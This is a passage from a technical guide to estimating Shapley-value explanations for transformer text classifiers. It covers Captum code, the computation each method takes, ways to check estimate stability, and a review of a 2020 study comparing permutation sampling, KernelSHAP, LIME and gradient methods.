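ids = tokenizer(text, return_tensors="pt")["input_ids"]
base = torch.full_like(ids, tokenizer.pad_token_id)
base[:, 0] = ids[:, 0]      # keep the opening marker
base[:, -1] = ids[:, -1]    # keep the closing marker

def prob(x):
    out = model(input_ids=x, attention_mask=torch.ones_like(x))
    return out.logits.softmax(-1)

label = prob(ids).argmax(-1).item()
svs = ShapleyValueSampling(prob)
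runs = torch.stack([
    svs.attribute(ids, baselines=base, target=label,
                  n_samples=1, perturbations_per_eval=32)
    for _ in range(25)])

score = runs.mean(0)
error = runs.std(0) / 25 ** 0.5
```

The only extra computation is 24 runs on the baseline. The opening and closing markers keep their own values in the baseline, as in Chen and Guo's method, so their scores are exactly zero. The attention mask, which controls which positions the model reads, stays at 1 throughout, so the model reads the padding tokens that replace missing words, although it normally ignores padding. Setting the mask to 0 at those positions would hide them completely, but this is a different value function and can give different scores.

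`KernelShap`, Captum's version of KernelSHAP, has the same defaults for the baseline, the features and the batch size. Its documentation gives the default number of samples as 50, but the code sets it to 25. The first two samples are always the full text and the empty one, which leaves 23 random coalitions. The code gives those two texts a weight of 1,000,000 and every other coalition a weight of 1, so it imposes the sum constraint only approximately. The regression fits an intercept and one coefficient per token, so 25 samples can't determine the scores of a text longer than 24 tokens, and the default is too small for almost any real document.

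For very short texts, Captum also offers `ShapleyValues`, an exact version that goes through every order. It takes $L\cdot L!$ forward passes, although $2^L$ would be enough if it stored and reused the value of each coalition. For six tokens, that is 4,320 passes instead of 64. Captum's documentation recommends it only for fewer than seven features, but a short script that stores the coalition values can handle 12 tokens in 4,096 passes, fewer than permutation sampling would need for 400 orders.

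## How much computation sampling takes

Nearly all the computation in a Shapley estimate goes into running the model, since shuffling the tokens and averaging their credits takes almost no time. The number of passes through the model is therefore a good first measure of how much computation an estimate takes. That number depends only on the method, its settings and sometimes the length of the text.

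### Passes per explanation

Saliency, input times gradient and guided backpropagation each take one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is. The two passes need about the same amount of arithmetic, because the forward pass multiplies each layer's input by a weight matrix and the backward pass multiplies the gradient by the transpose of that matrix. Training takes more computation per example because it also needs a gradient for every weight, which isn't needed for an explanation. Integrated gradients repeats both passes at each of $s$ points on the line from the baseline to the text.

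The other methods need only forward passes. Occlusion takes one pass for the full text and one for each token removed. LIME and KernelSHAP take one for each of $n$ coalitions. Permutation sampling takes one per token in each order, plus one for the baseline.

| Method | Passes | 27 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, input times gradient, guided backpropagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 | 2 |
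| Integrated gradients, 20 points | $s$ forward, $s$ backward | 40 | 40 |
| Occlusion | $L+1$ forward | 28 | 513 |
| LIME or KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | $n$ forward | 200 | 200 |
| KernelSHAP, default in the SHAP library | $2L+2048$ forward | 2,102 | 3,072 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | $25L+1$ forward | 676 | 12,801 |

The first length is typical of a pair of short sentences, and the second is the longest input that BERT accepts. At 512 tokens, sampling takes about 6,400 times as many passes as saliency and 320 times as many as integrated gradients. At either length, it takes about 25 times as many as occlusion, because occlusion removes each token only once, while sampling adds each token once per order.

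LIME and KernelSHAP need more computation on long texts than the row for 200 coalitions shows, because 200 coalitions are too few for KernelSHAP to determine the scores of 512 tokens. In practice, $n$ has to grow with the length of the text too.

Each pass also takes more computation on a longer text. A token replaced by padding still takes up a position, so evaluating a coalition of three tokens takes as much arithmetic as evaluating the full text. The computation per pass and the number of passes both grow at least in proportion to $L$, so the total grows at least as fast as $L^2$. Going from 27 to 512 tokens multiplies the length by 19 and the total computation by at least 360. Deleting the missing tokens instead of replacing them would roughly halve the arithmetic, since the average coalition contains half the tokens, but it would also change the value function.

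### When explaining costs more than training

*Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers* (Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller, 2021) compares this computation with the computation needed to train the classifier. In its example, training on 100,000 texts for 10 epochs takes a million forward passes and a million backward passes. Explaining one 512-token text with 20 orders takes 20 × 512 = 10,240 passes, so explaining about 195 texts takes as many passes as training. Integrated gradients with 20 points takes 40 passes per text, so it reaches the same total after 50,000 texts.

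The example treats all passes as equal, although a backward pass in training takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward one. After correcting for this, explaining about 290 texts by sampling takes as much computation as adapting the model, which hardly changes the conclusion. The example also leaves out pretraining, which takes far more computation than adapting the model to the task. Even so, a company that explained every decision of a deployed classifier would soon use more computation on explanations than it had used to adapt the model.

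Schwarzenberg and colleagues count passes rather than seconds because the number of passes hardly depends on the hardware or the program. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but the count doesn't show how long a job will take.

### The operation counts in the 2020 study

Atanasova and colleagues report each method's computation in a column labelled "FLOPs", short for floating-point operations, which are single additions and multiplications. They applied the methods to classifiers for three tasks. In e-SNLI, the classifier is given two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The other two tasks are judging the sentiment of movie reviews and of tweets. The figures below are for their Transformer, a version of BERT with 110 million parameters.

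| Method | e-SNLI | Movie reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.4 | 834.9 | 20.5 |
| Shapley value sampling | 17,800,000 | 3,000,000,000 | 12,900,000 |
| LIME | 239,000 | 498,000,000 | 28,200,000 |
| Occlusion | 633,000 | 80,500,000 | 586,000 |
| Saliency | 53,800 | 659,000 | 49,300 |

Sampling took roughly 330 times as much computation as saliency on e-SNLI, 4,500 times as much on movie reviews and 260 times as much on tweets. It took 22 to 37 times as much as occlusion. The other gradient methods were within about 1% of saliency, so the choice among them makes no practical difference to the amount of computation. Computation also grew with text length about as expected from the number of passes. From e-SNLI to movie reviews, of which BERT can read only up to 512 tokens, the computation for saliency rose by a factor of 12 and that for sampling by a factor of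 169, a little more than 12 squared.

However, these numbers can't include all the operations that the model performed. BERT's twelve layers contain about 85 million weights, and each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. A single forward pass on 27 tokens therefore takes more than 4 billion operations, but the table lists 53,800 for a forward and a backward pass together. Atanasova and colleagues also list 6,120 operations for assigning random scores on e-SNLI, which doesn't require running the model. Their figure for saliency, which runs all of BERT, is only nine times as high.

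Only the ratios are usable, and some of those look wrong. The computation LIME needs depends mainly on the number of coalitions, so it should be about the same for tweets and for e-SNLI. But it was 118 times as high on tweets, where LIME took more than twice as much computation as sampling. On e-SNLI, LIME took only 4.4 times as much as saliency, which would be about nine forward passes, far too few to fit a coefficient for each of 27 tokens. Either the settings differed between tasks or the measurement missed part of the computation.

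The results for the other two architectures are even stranger. Sampling and occlusion run the same model on texts of the same length, so for any model, the ratio of sampling's computation to occlusion's should be close to the number of orders. On e-SNLI, the ratio is 28 for BERT, but 625 for a convolutional network and 3.4 for a recurrent network. Sampling also appears to take twice as much computation on the convolutional network as on BERT, although BERT is by far the larger model.

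These discrepancies make it hard to infer how many orders the study used. It describes using a fixed number of random perturbations but doesn't give the number. If the program drew 25 orders, Captum's default, the pass counts would predict that sampling on BERT takes 343 times as much computation as saliency on e-SNLI and 257 times as much on tweets. The reported ratios are close to this, at about 330 and 260. But the predictions for the other architectures are so far off that 25 is only a plausible guess. The study is good evidence that sampling takes hundreds or thousands of times as much computation as a gradient, though the exact ratio remains uncertain.

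### Seconds per text

Yang and colleagues timed both estimators, run with Captum, on an A100 data-centre graphics processor. They explained two BERT classifiers, one for the sentiment of Yelp reviews and one for MNLI, a sentence-pair task like e-SNLI.

| Setting | Yelp reviews | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 183.72 s | 128.07 s |
| KernelSHAP, 25 coalitions | 1.92 s | 0.33 s |
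| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 3.47 s | 2.04 s |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 33.40 s | 20.39 s |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 123.29 s | 89.48 s |

The introduction to their paper attributes the 183 seconds to KernelSHAP, but their results table lists that time for permutation sampling. The extra time makes the rankings more stable, but it adds up over a dataset. Yang and colleagues computed 25-order explanations for 25,000 Yelp reviews, which at 183.72 seconds each comes to 1,276 hours, or 53 days on one processor.

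The paper does not time a gradient method, but it reports that KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions took more than 150 times as long as one forward pass. A forward pass therefore took less than 0.023 seconds, and a forward and a backward pass together would take about 0.05 seconds at most. Shapley value sampling on one Yelp review took at least 3,700 times as long.

Sampling Yelp reviews took only 1.4 times as long as sampling MNLI sentence pairs, although the reviews are usually several times as long and should need several times as many passes. KernelSHAP needed about 0.010 seconds per coalition on MNLI. At that speed, 128 seconds is enough for about 12,500 passes, close to the 12,801 needed for 25 orders on a 512-token input. Most likely, the program padded every text to 512 tokens and Captum treated each padding position as a feature to be scored. If so, most of those passes replaced one padding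 token with another and changed nothing. Without padding, an MNLI pair of 40 tokens needs only 1,001 passes, which would take about 10 seconds.

Anyone who pads texts to a common length should therefore check the number of features before starting a long run. Schwarzenberg and colleagues grouped all the special tokens, including the padding, into one feature. With 20 orders, one of their sentence pairs took 380 passes and another took 700. Without the grouping, each would have taken 2,600, because the inputs were padded to 130 tokens.

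Their own running times vary with the model and the hardware:

| Method and model | Texts | Processor | Total time | Per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, XLNet | about 10,000 sentence pairs | Quadro P5000 | 48 h 22 min | 17 s |
| Sampling, ELECTRA (small) | about 8,000 sentence pairs | RTX 6000 | over 18 h | 8 s |
| Integrated gradients, BERT | 25,000 movie reviews | Titan V | 7 h 17 min | 1.0 s |
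| Integrated gradients, RoBERTa | 7,600 news texts | RTX 2080 Ti | over 2 h 15 min | 1.1 s |

Integrated gradients were much faster per text, even though the reviews and news inputs were up to 512 tokens long, about four times the limit for the sentence pairs. The exact ratios mean little because the model and processor differ in every row. Schwarzenberg and colleagues also ran both methods on one text at a time, partly because of memory problems, and expect that a better program could speed up both.

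### What batching changes

Batching reduces the number of calls to the model, and often the running time, but the model must still process every perturbed text. Once a batch is large enough to fully use the graphics processor, making it larger saves almost no additional time.

The difficulty of parallelizing permutation sampling comes more from the usual programs than from the method. Yang and colleagues describe it as harder to parallelize than KernelSHAP because it follows each order one token at a time. But the shuffle fixes every coalition in an order before the model runs, so the model can evaluate them together and the program can subtract consecutive values afterward. Captum already batches consecutive steps, but only within one order, so a 27-token text still takes at least 26 calls. A custom program could put all 676 perturbed texts in a few large batches.

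Batching also speeds up gradient methods, because one forward and one backward pass can process 32 different reviews at once. Batching only one of the two methods would therefore bias the comparison in its favor. If both methods keep the processor equally busy, the ratio of their running times should be close to the ratio of their pass counts.

### Memory

Sampling does have an advantage in memory, because it needs no backward pass. To compute a gradient, the program has to keep each layer's intermediate results until the backward pass reaches that layer. Captum turns off gradient tracking during sampling, so the program can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them.

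The attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on every other, show the size of the difference. BERT has 12 layers with 12 sets of these weights each. For 512 tokens stored at four bytes per number, a gradient method has to keep

$$12\times12\times512^2\times4\ \text{bytes}\approx151\ \text{MB}$$

for a single text. Without gradients, only one layer's weights need to be in memory at a time, which is about 12.6 MB per text. A batch of 32 perturbed texts then needs about 400 MB. Other intermediate results add to both figures, and some newer programs recompute attention weights instead of storing them.

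Plain gradients rarely cause memory problems on a model of this size. Integrated gradients can, because their memory use grows with the number of points as well as the length of the text, according to Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*. With 20 points in memory at once, the attention weights for one 512-token text take up 3 GB. Processing the points in smaller groups reduces memory use without changing the scores or the number of passes.

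### Large language models

Sampling takes more computation for models that generate text, because each pass requires more and there are many outputs to explain. According to Mindful Modeler's newsletter post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, computing Shapley values for one output token takes a couple of hundred calls or more. For an answer of several tokens, the post describes repeating the whole calculation for each one, with the earlier part of the answer added to the prompt and left intact. An eight-token question with a six-token answer then has 48 scores. At 200 calls per output token, that answer takes 1,200 calls, and an answer of 200 tokens takes 40,000.

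Users can avoid most of this repetition if they can read the model's probabilities for a text of their choosing. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) generate the answer once from the full prompt. For every coalition, they then measure the probability the model assigns to each token of that answer. A language model can compute all these probabilities for a coalition in one forward pass, so the number of passes doesn't have to grow with the length of the answer.

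Their larger saving comes from scoring whole documents instead of tokens. They study systems that retrieve documents and give them to a language model with the user's question, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. For $D$ documents, they evaluate $\min(2^D, 10D)$ coalitions, which means all 32 coalitions for five documents and 100 coalitions for ten. On ten questions with ten documents each, generating the answer and explaining it with KernelSHAP took 27.1 seconds on average, ranging from 18.4 to 38.8 seconds. LIME took 28.7 seconds. A version of KernelSHAP that repeats the regression on many subsets of the same coalitions took 27.7 seconds, which confirms that the regression takes little time compared with running the model.

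Scoring single words would be far slower. The passages in that dataset average 56 words, so ten contain about 560, and 25 orders would take 14,001 passes instead of 100. Each coalition in the timing test took at most 0.27 seconds, including the time to generate the answer. At that speed, a word-level explanation of one answer would take about an hour.

Randl and colleagues do score tokens in the smaller model that retrieves the documents. They use integrated gradients there because the number of passes doesn't grow with the document's length. They found that 100 points were enough, which takes 200 passes. When they tested LIME and KernelSHAP on the same model, they had to group neighbouring tokens into at most 63 units to keep the running time acceptable. A 512-token document then has 57 units of up to nine tokens, and at ten coalitions per unit, scoring it takes 570 passes.

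Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, so gradient methods can't be used on a commercial model available only through an online service. Sampling still works there, but the user pays for every call. A 1,000-token prompt with 25 orders takes 25,001 calls. These use about 25 million input tokens if missing tokens are replaced, or about half as many if they are deleted. At one dollar per million input tokens, one explanation would cost about $12 to $25.

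Some services also don't return the probabilities the value function needs. When Mindful Modeler published the post, GPT-5 and Claude returned none, and GPT-4 and Gemini returned them only for the most likely tokens. Without probabilities, the user can record only whether the model's top token changed, and most coalitions will show no effect. The simplest way to reduce the cost is to group the prompt into sentences or paragraphs, and this is usually the only affordable way for a long prompt on a paid service.

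## How to tell whether the estimate is stable

An explanation is stable if rerunning the sampling with a different random seed gives nearly the same scores. Checking this takes at least one extra run but doesn't require knowing the true Shapley values.

### Checking a single explanation

1. Decide what the explanation has to establish, such as which five words matter most or whether "good" counts for or against the class.
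2. Run the estimate with about five seeds, keeping the model, text, baseline and number of samples the same.
3. For each pair of runs, compute the rank correlation of the scores and count how many of the top five or ten tokens the runs share. Average both over the pairs.
4. Average the runs into one explanation and put an error bar on each score.
5. If the runs disagree on the conclusion from step 1, or the error bars leave it open, increase the number of samples and repeat with new seeds.

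The repeated runs aren't wasted, since five runs of 25 orders average into one explanation based on 125.

The usual rank correlation is Spearman's. If $d_i$ is the difference between token $i$'s ranks in two runs and no scores are tied, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{L(L^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. In a long text it mostly reflects the order of words that hardly matter, so the number of top tokens that the two rankings share is also worth computing. Two random rankings of $L$ tokens have, on average, $K^2/L$ tokens in common among their top $K$. For the top ten, that is four tokens in a 25-token text and half a token in a 200-token text.

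With permutation sampling, a first check needs no extra runs of the model. The Captum code given earlier keeps the credits from each of its 25 orders, so we can split them into two halves and compare:

```python
from scipy.stats import spearmanr

a = runs[:12].mean(0)[0, 1:-1]     # first 12 orders, without the markers
b = runs[12:24].mean(0)[0, 1:-1]   # next 12 orders
r = spearmanr(a.tolist(), b.tolist()).statistic
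r_24 = 2 * r / (1 + r)             # expected agreement with 24 orders
shared = set(a.topk(5).indices.tolist()) & set(b.topk(5).indices.tolist())
```

The line for `r_24` uses the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a longer test would be. Let $V$ be the variance of the true scores across tokens and $E$ the average error variance from a single order. Two independent runs of $m$ orders then have a correlation of about $V/(V+E/m)$. If that correlation is $r$, runs with $k$ times as many orders should have a correlation of

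$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

This is exact only for ordinary correlations, but it also works well for ranks, as the figures below show.

### Error bars and how many samples they call for

KernelSHAP doesn't produce a credit for each sample, as permutation sampling does, so the spread of the credits can't give its standard error. Covert and Lee instead fit the regression separately on several batches of coalitions and measure how much the scores vary between batches. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, so with 10,000 coalitions in ten batches of 1,000, the standard error of the full estimate is the standard deviation between batches divided by $\sqrt{10}$. Each batch needs more coalitions than the text has tokens.

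Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard error is less than a fraction $t$, such as 0.01, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. A short pilot run can predict how many samples this will take:

$$N\approx\frac{1}{t^2}\left(\frac{\max_i\sigma_i}{\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma_i/\sqrt{n}$ is the standard error of score $i$ after $n$ samples. For permutation sampling on "not very good", the rule requires about 4,500 orders at $t=0.01$ and about 180 at $t=0.05$.

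This rule sets one standard of precision for every token. If only the ranking matters, it makes more sense to test the ranking directly. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, estimate that separating features $i$ and $j$ takes

$$n=\left(\frac{z}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)$$

samples for each, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. The formula assumes independent errors, so in permutation sampling the variance of the difference between the two tokens' credits should replace the sum. For "good" and "very", the scores differ by 0.10 and that variance is 0.118, which gives about 45 orders. A test with exactly this many orders would succeed only about half the time, because the estimated gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. Doubling the number raises the chance to about 80%.

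The number of samples needed to separate two tokens rises quickly as the gap between their scores shrinks. If the scores differ by 0.005 and the tokens' credits are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, separating them takes about 3,070 orders, or 307,000 forward passes on a 100-token text. No number of samples can separate two tokens with equal scores. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that finds the top $k$ features with high probability and concentrates its samples where they help most. Goldwasser and Hooker describe the method as accepting a wrong feature if its score is close enough to those of the true top $k$. That tolerance seems sensible for text, where many words have almost the same score.

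Sampling until a test passes produces too many false passes, because each new look at the data is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker either use a stricter test that allows repeated looks or discard the samples behind a failed comparison and draw new ones. A simple version of the second approach uses a pilot run to choose the number of orders, then tests only on new orders.

The tests were tried on neural networks for five tabular datasets, with 30 inputs per dataset explained 50 times each. The certified rankings were wrong no more often than the chosen error rate allowed, but often the tests could certify very little. At a 5% error rate on a credit dataset with 20 features, they could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

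### Five seeds on two BERT classifiers

Yang and colleagues measured stability on 500 texts each from Yelp and MNLI. They explained a fine-tuned BERT classifier's prediction on each text five times, with a different seed each time. The table gives the average agreement between two runs.

| Estimator | Yelp: rank correlation | Shared top 5 | Shared top 10 | MNLI: rank correlation | Shared top 5 | Shared top 10 |
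|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 coalitions | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.45 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 3.41 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 2.47 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 4.37 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 4.38 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 6.09 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 6.93 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 7.74 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 7.02 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 7.46 |

With 25 coalitions, KernelSHAP's rankings were close to random. On MNLI, the top five tokens from two runs had an average of 0.97 tokens in common, as many as two random rankings of a 26-token text would share. With 200 coalitions, one of the typical settings in earlier work according to Yang and colleagues, two explanations of the same Yelp review shared only about one of their top five tokens.

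Yang and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.40 as acceptable, and reaching it on Yelp takes thousands of coalitions. This standard is lenient, because at 0.37 two runs still disagreed on about half of the top five words. Anyone who wants to name the most important words needs a much higher correlation.

They also call permutation sampling with 25 orders the most stable estimator, but their results only partly support this. KernelSHAP with 8,000 coalitions did slightly better on all three measures on MNLI and had more overlap in the top five on Yelp, and it took about 70% as long on both datasets. Permutation sampling was clearly ahead only in rank correlation on Yelp.

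That lead probably comes partly from how the two methods distribute their errors. In permutation sampling, a token's error depends on the spread of its own credits, so words that rarely affect the output get nearly the same score in every run. KernelSHAP's regression spreads errors over all the tokens, which changes the order of the unimportant words between runs, and these make up most of a long review. Padding may have added to the difference. If the program scored padding positions, as seems likely from the running times, permutation sampling gave them exactly zero every time, while KernelSHAP gave them small random scores.

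Agreement also fell as texts got longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues explain that single words and short phrases can have large effects on the output, and that a longer text has more phrases, each less likely to appear in the sample. The gaps between scores also tend to be smaller in longer texts. A sample size that works for short texts may therefore be too small for long ones, so it is best to run the check on the longest texts in a dataset.

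### Low squared error with unstable rankings

Researchers often compare two explanations by the mean squared difference between their scores. On Yelp, this was 0.00 with 25 coalitions, 0.82 with 200, 0.03 with 2,000 and 0.01 with 8,000. Using 25 coalitions therefore looks best by this measure, even though it gives the least stable ranking.

The regression probably explains the pattern. Twenty-five coalitions can't determine the scores of a long review, and if the software picks the smallest scores that fit, they will be close to zero in every run. The scores will then differ very little between runs, even if they rank the tokens differently. When the number of coalitions is close to the number of tokens, the regression only just has a unique solution, and a slightly different sample can produce very different and very large scores.

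Squared error can also mislead when the regression works well, because scores in long texts are small. For example, if four words score 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 in one run and 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 in the next, the mean squared difference is only 0.0005, even though the ranking has reversed.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found the same problem in tabular data. They ran each explanation five times and compared the differences between runs with a reference level from randomly generated explanations. The straight-line distance between two sets of scores almost never exceeded the reference level. But for a transformer built for tables, the top three features differed by more than the reference level in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. On a dataset of loan applicants, even the top feature changed in 43% of comparisons. High-confidence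 predictions could also have unstable explanations.

The loan dataset has only ten features, and KernelSHAP had enough samples to evaluate all 1,024 coalitions, so the variation must have come from the 100 randomly drawn data rows that supplied the missing values. A text explanation has the same source of variation if it draws replacement words at random, but not if it uses a fixed padding or mask token.

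### Comparing the estimators per second

Yang and colleagues also ran permutation sampling with 2, 3 and 5 orders and compared the rankings with a reference made from 25 orders. They don't give running times for 2, 3 or 5 orders, so the times below for those settings assume that time is proportional to the number of orders.

| Estimator | Yelp: seconds | Correlation with reference | MNLI: seconds | Correlation with reference |
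|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 3.5 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 33.4 | 0.51 | 20.4 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 123.3 | 0.70 | 89.5 | 0.74 |
| Permutation sampling, 2 orders | 14.7 | 0.52 | 10.2 | 0.41 |
| Permutation sampling, 3 orders | 22.0 | 0.60 | 15.4 | 0.47 |
| Permutation sampling, 5 orders | 36.7 | 0.69 | 25.6 | 0.55 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 183.7 | 0.84 | 128.1 | 0.75 |

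On Yelp, permutation sampling was clearly more efficient. Two orders matched KernelSHAP with 2,000 coalitions in less than half the time, and five orders nearly matched it with 8,000 coalitions in 30% of the time. On MNLI, KernelSHAP with 2,000 coalitions beat five orders and was faster. So neither method was more efficient on both datasets. Leaving out the padding could change the comparison, since each order would take fewer passes and KernelSHAP would need fewer coalitions.

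These figures also test the Spearman–Brown formula. From the correlation of 0.84 between two 25-order runs on Yelp, it predicts that estimates from 2, 3 and 5 orders will correlate with the reference at 0.50, 0.57 and 0.66. The measured values were 0.52, 0.60 and 0.69, and the predictions for MNLI were equally close. By the same formula, two runs would need about 90 orders each to reach a correlation of 0.95 on Yelp, which would take 11 minutes per review at the measured speed. On MNLI they would need about 160 each. The formula overestimates the improvement for KernelSHAP. On Yelp, it predicts a rise from 0.37 at 2,000 coalitions to 0.70 at 8,000, but the measured value at 8,000 was 0.63.

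### Why a sampled reference is not the truth

Yang and colleagues used 25 orders as their reference because they could not compute exact values, and they describe it as a proxy. The reference therefore has random errors. If two such runs correlate at 0.84 on Yelp and their errors are independent, even exact Shapley values would correlate with the reference at only about $\sqrt{0.84}=0.92$. The corresponding figure for MNLI is 0.87. KernelSHAP's correlation of 0.70 with the reference, using 8,000 coalitions, corresponds to about 0.76 with the exact values.

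Comparing runs also can't reveal an error that is the same in every run. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) measured how well explanations agreed between reruns. LIME's agreement was 0.136 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The SHAP library's Partition Explainer, which scores nested groups of tokens, was deterministic for two of the three detectors, so its reruns on those two always agreed. This agreement doesn't show how close its scores are to the Shapley values of the individual tokens.

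Hwang and colleagues found a similar gap between stability and accuracy. Replacing the randomly drawn background rows with a few cluster averages made the runs much more alike. On the loan data, however, the top three features in 78% to 90% of these explanations differed from those in the full-background explanation by more than the reference level. The averages had changed the value function, so the runs gave consistent estimates of a different set of Shapley values.

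### Errors measured against exact values

Some classifiers have a mathematical structure that makes their Shapley values computable almost exactly. In *QuadraSHAP*, Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) used these near-exact values to measure sampling errors on text. They trained support vector classifiers, an older type of model, on four collections of short texts and explained 20 texts from each. Both estimators came from the SHAP library and were set to 1,000 samples, and the values for missing features came from 30 training texts.

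For each text, they took the largest error in any feature's score and divided it by the largest true score. The table gives medians.

| Collection | KernelSHAP: error | Seconds | Shapley sampling: error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 26% | 9.1 | 54% | 0.9 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 12% | 19.7 | 38% | 1.6 |
| SMS Spam | 43% | 3.2 | 85% | 0.4 |
| Emotion | 10% | 10.8 | 16% | 1.0 |

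An error of 43% of the largest score can easily move an unimportant word into the top few. KernelSHAP was more accurate than the sampling method on 61 of the 80 texts, but it took 8 to 12 times as long. In the SHAP library, KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition with all 30 background texts, while the sampling method draws one background text at a time. Since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, giving the sampling method the same running time would have cut its median error to about a third, making it more accurate than KernelSHAP on all four collections.

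The sampling method in this comparison also differs from the permutation sampling that Yang and colleagues used. It estimates each feature separately, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did, so the 1,000 samples are divided among the features. The classifiers have 5,000 features, each measuring how prominent one word or word pair is in the text. The method samples only those whose value in the explained text differs from their value in at least one background text. Each text probably has hundreds of these, which leaves only a few samples per feature.

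The exact percentages therefore don't apply to transformers. A transformer explanation usually scores only the tokens in the text and often uses a single fixed baseline, both of which make the estimate easier. But transformers may also combine words in more complicated ways, which would make the credits vary more and the estimate harder. For transformers too, 1,000 samples can leave large errors when hundreds of features need scores. Mohammadi and colleagues left long film reviews out of the experiment because they judged that a reliable estimate would need far more than 1,000 samples.

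For transformers, exact values are available only for short texts. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on texts of 14 tokens, which have 16,384 coalitions. With 1,440 runs of the model, enough for about 100 orders, permutation sampling had a mean squared error of 0.00062 (a typical error of about 0.025 per score), and an improved version of KernelSHAP had 0.000077 (about 0.009 per score). Permutation sampling would need about eight times as many runs to be as accurate.

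Anyone can run this kind of test on their own classifier by computing exact values for a few texts of 12 to 14 tokens and comparing them with the sampled scores. A large error on these short texts is a strong warning about longer ones, but a small error doesn't guarantee that the same number of orders will be enough for a full-length review.

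## The 2020 comparison in which gradient methods did better

Even an exact Shapley estimate can be a poor guide to which words a model relied on, because accuracy here only means closeness to the Shapley values of the chosen value function. Judging how good a guide it is requires comparing it with other methods. The claim that gradient methods do better on text goes back to Atanasova and colleagues, who concluded that gradient-based explanations performed best on all three of their tasks and all three model architectures. Their detailed results support this strongly for faithfulness and less consistently for their other measures.

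### Datasets, models and methods

The study used three datasets in which people had marked the words that justify each label.

| Dataset | Task | Average tokens | Tokens marked | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | relation between two sentences | 27.4 | 5.3 | 9,824 |
| Movie reviews | sentiment | 834.9 | 56.2 | 199 |
| Tweets | sentiment | 20.5 | 10.0 | 2,748 |

In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence describes an adult who "holds a stick" and the second describes an adult walking away "empty-handed". Annotators marked those two phrases as the reason for the label "contradiction".

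For each dataset, Atanasova and colleagues trained a convolutional network (CNN), which looks at short windows of words, a recurrent network (LSTM), which reads the words in sequence, and BERT. They trained each one with five different random seeds, for a total of 45 classifiers. They also kept five untrained copies of each, with random weights. BERT performed best, with F1 scores of 0.89 on e-SNLI, 0.86 on movie reviews and 0.78 on tweets. F1 combines precision and recall, and the study averages it over the classes. The LSTM reached only 0.57 on movie reviews, where giving every review the same label would score 0.33.

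The 2020 study compared permutation sampling, occlusion, LIME and three gradient methods: saliency, input times gradient and guided backpropagation. It tested each gradient method twice, once with the mean and once with the L2 norm, and used random scores as a control. It did not include integrated gradients or KernelSHAP.

### The five measures

Human agreement measures plausibility, not faithfulness. It is the average precision of the scores for the correct label. The program goes down the tokens from highest score to lowest and, each time it reaches an annotated token, records the share of tokens so far that are annotated. It then averages these shares. If a text has two annotated tokens and a method ranks them first and third, the result is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

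Confidence indication tests how well the scores predict the model's confidence. The program compares each token's score for the predicted class with its scores for the other classes and adds up the differences over the text. A logistic regression then predicts the model's confidence from the result, and the measure is its average error. Because BERT's confidence is nearly always high, the study also reports errors after repeating the lower-confidence examples until all confidence levels are equally common.

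The paper measures faithfulness with the deletion test, using F1 for performance. Lower scores are better in the results table, which fits the area under the performance curve. The paper's formula instead gives the area under the drop in performance, which would make higher scores better. Only the first reading fits the numbers. Occlusion scores 69 on movie reviews with BERT, but the area under the drop could hardly exceed 50 there, since F1 falls from 0.86 to about 0.33 when a classifier is reduced to guessing one label.

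Rationale consistency measures whether models that process a text alike also get similar explanations for it. For two models of the same architecture, the program calculates how far apart their internal activations are on a text and how far apart their explanations are. The score is the Spearman correlation between these two distances. The untrained models supply pairs that process the text very differently.

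Dataset consistency applies the same idea to a single model and pairs of texts. If the model processes two texts alike, their explanations should be alike. Atanasova and colleagues used 2,000 pairs with the most words in common and 2,000 random pairs from each dataset.

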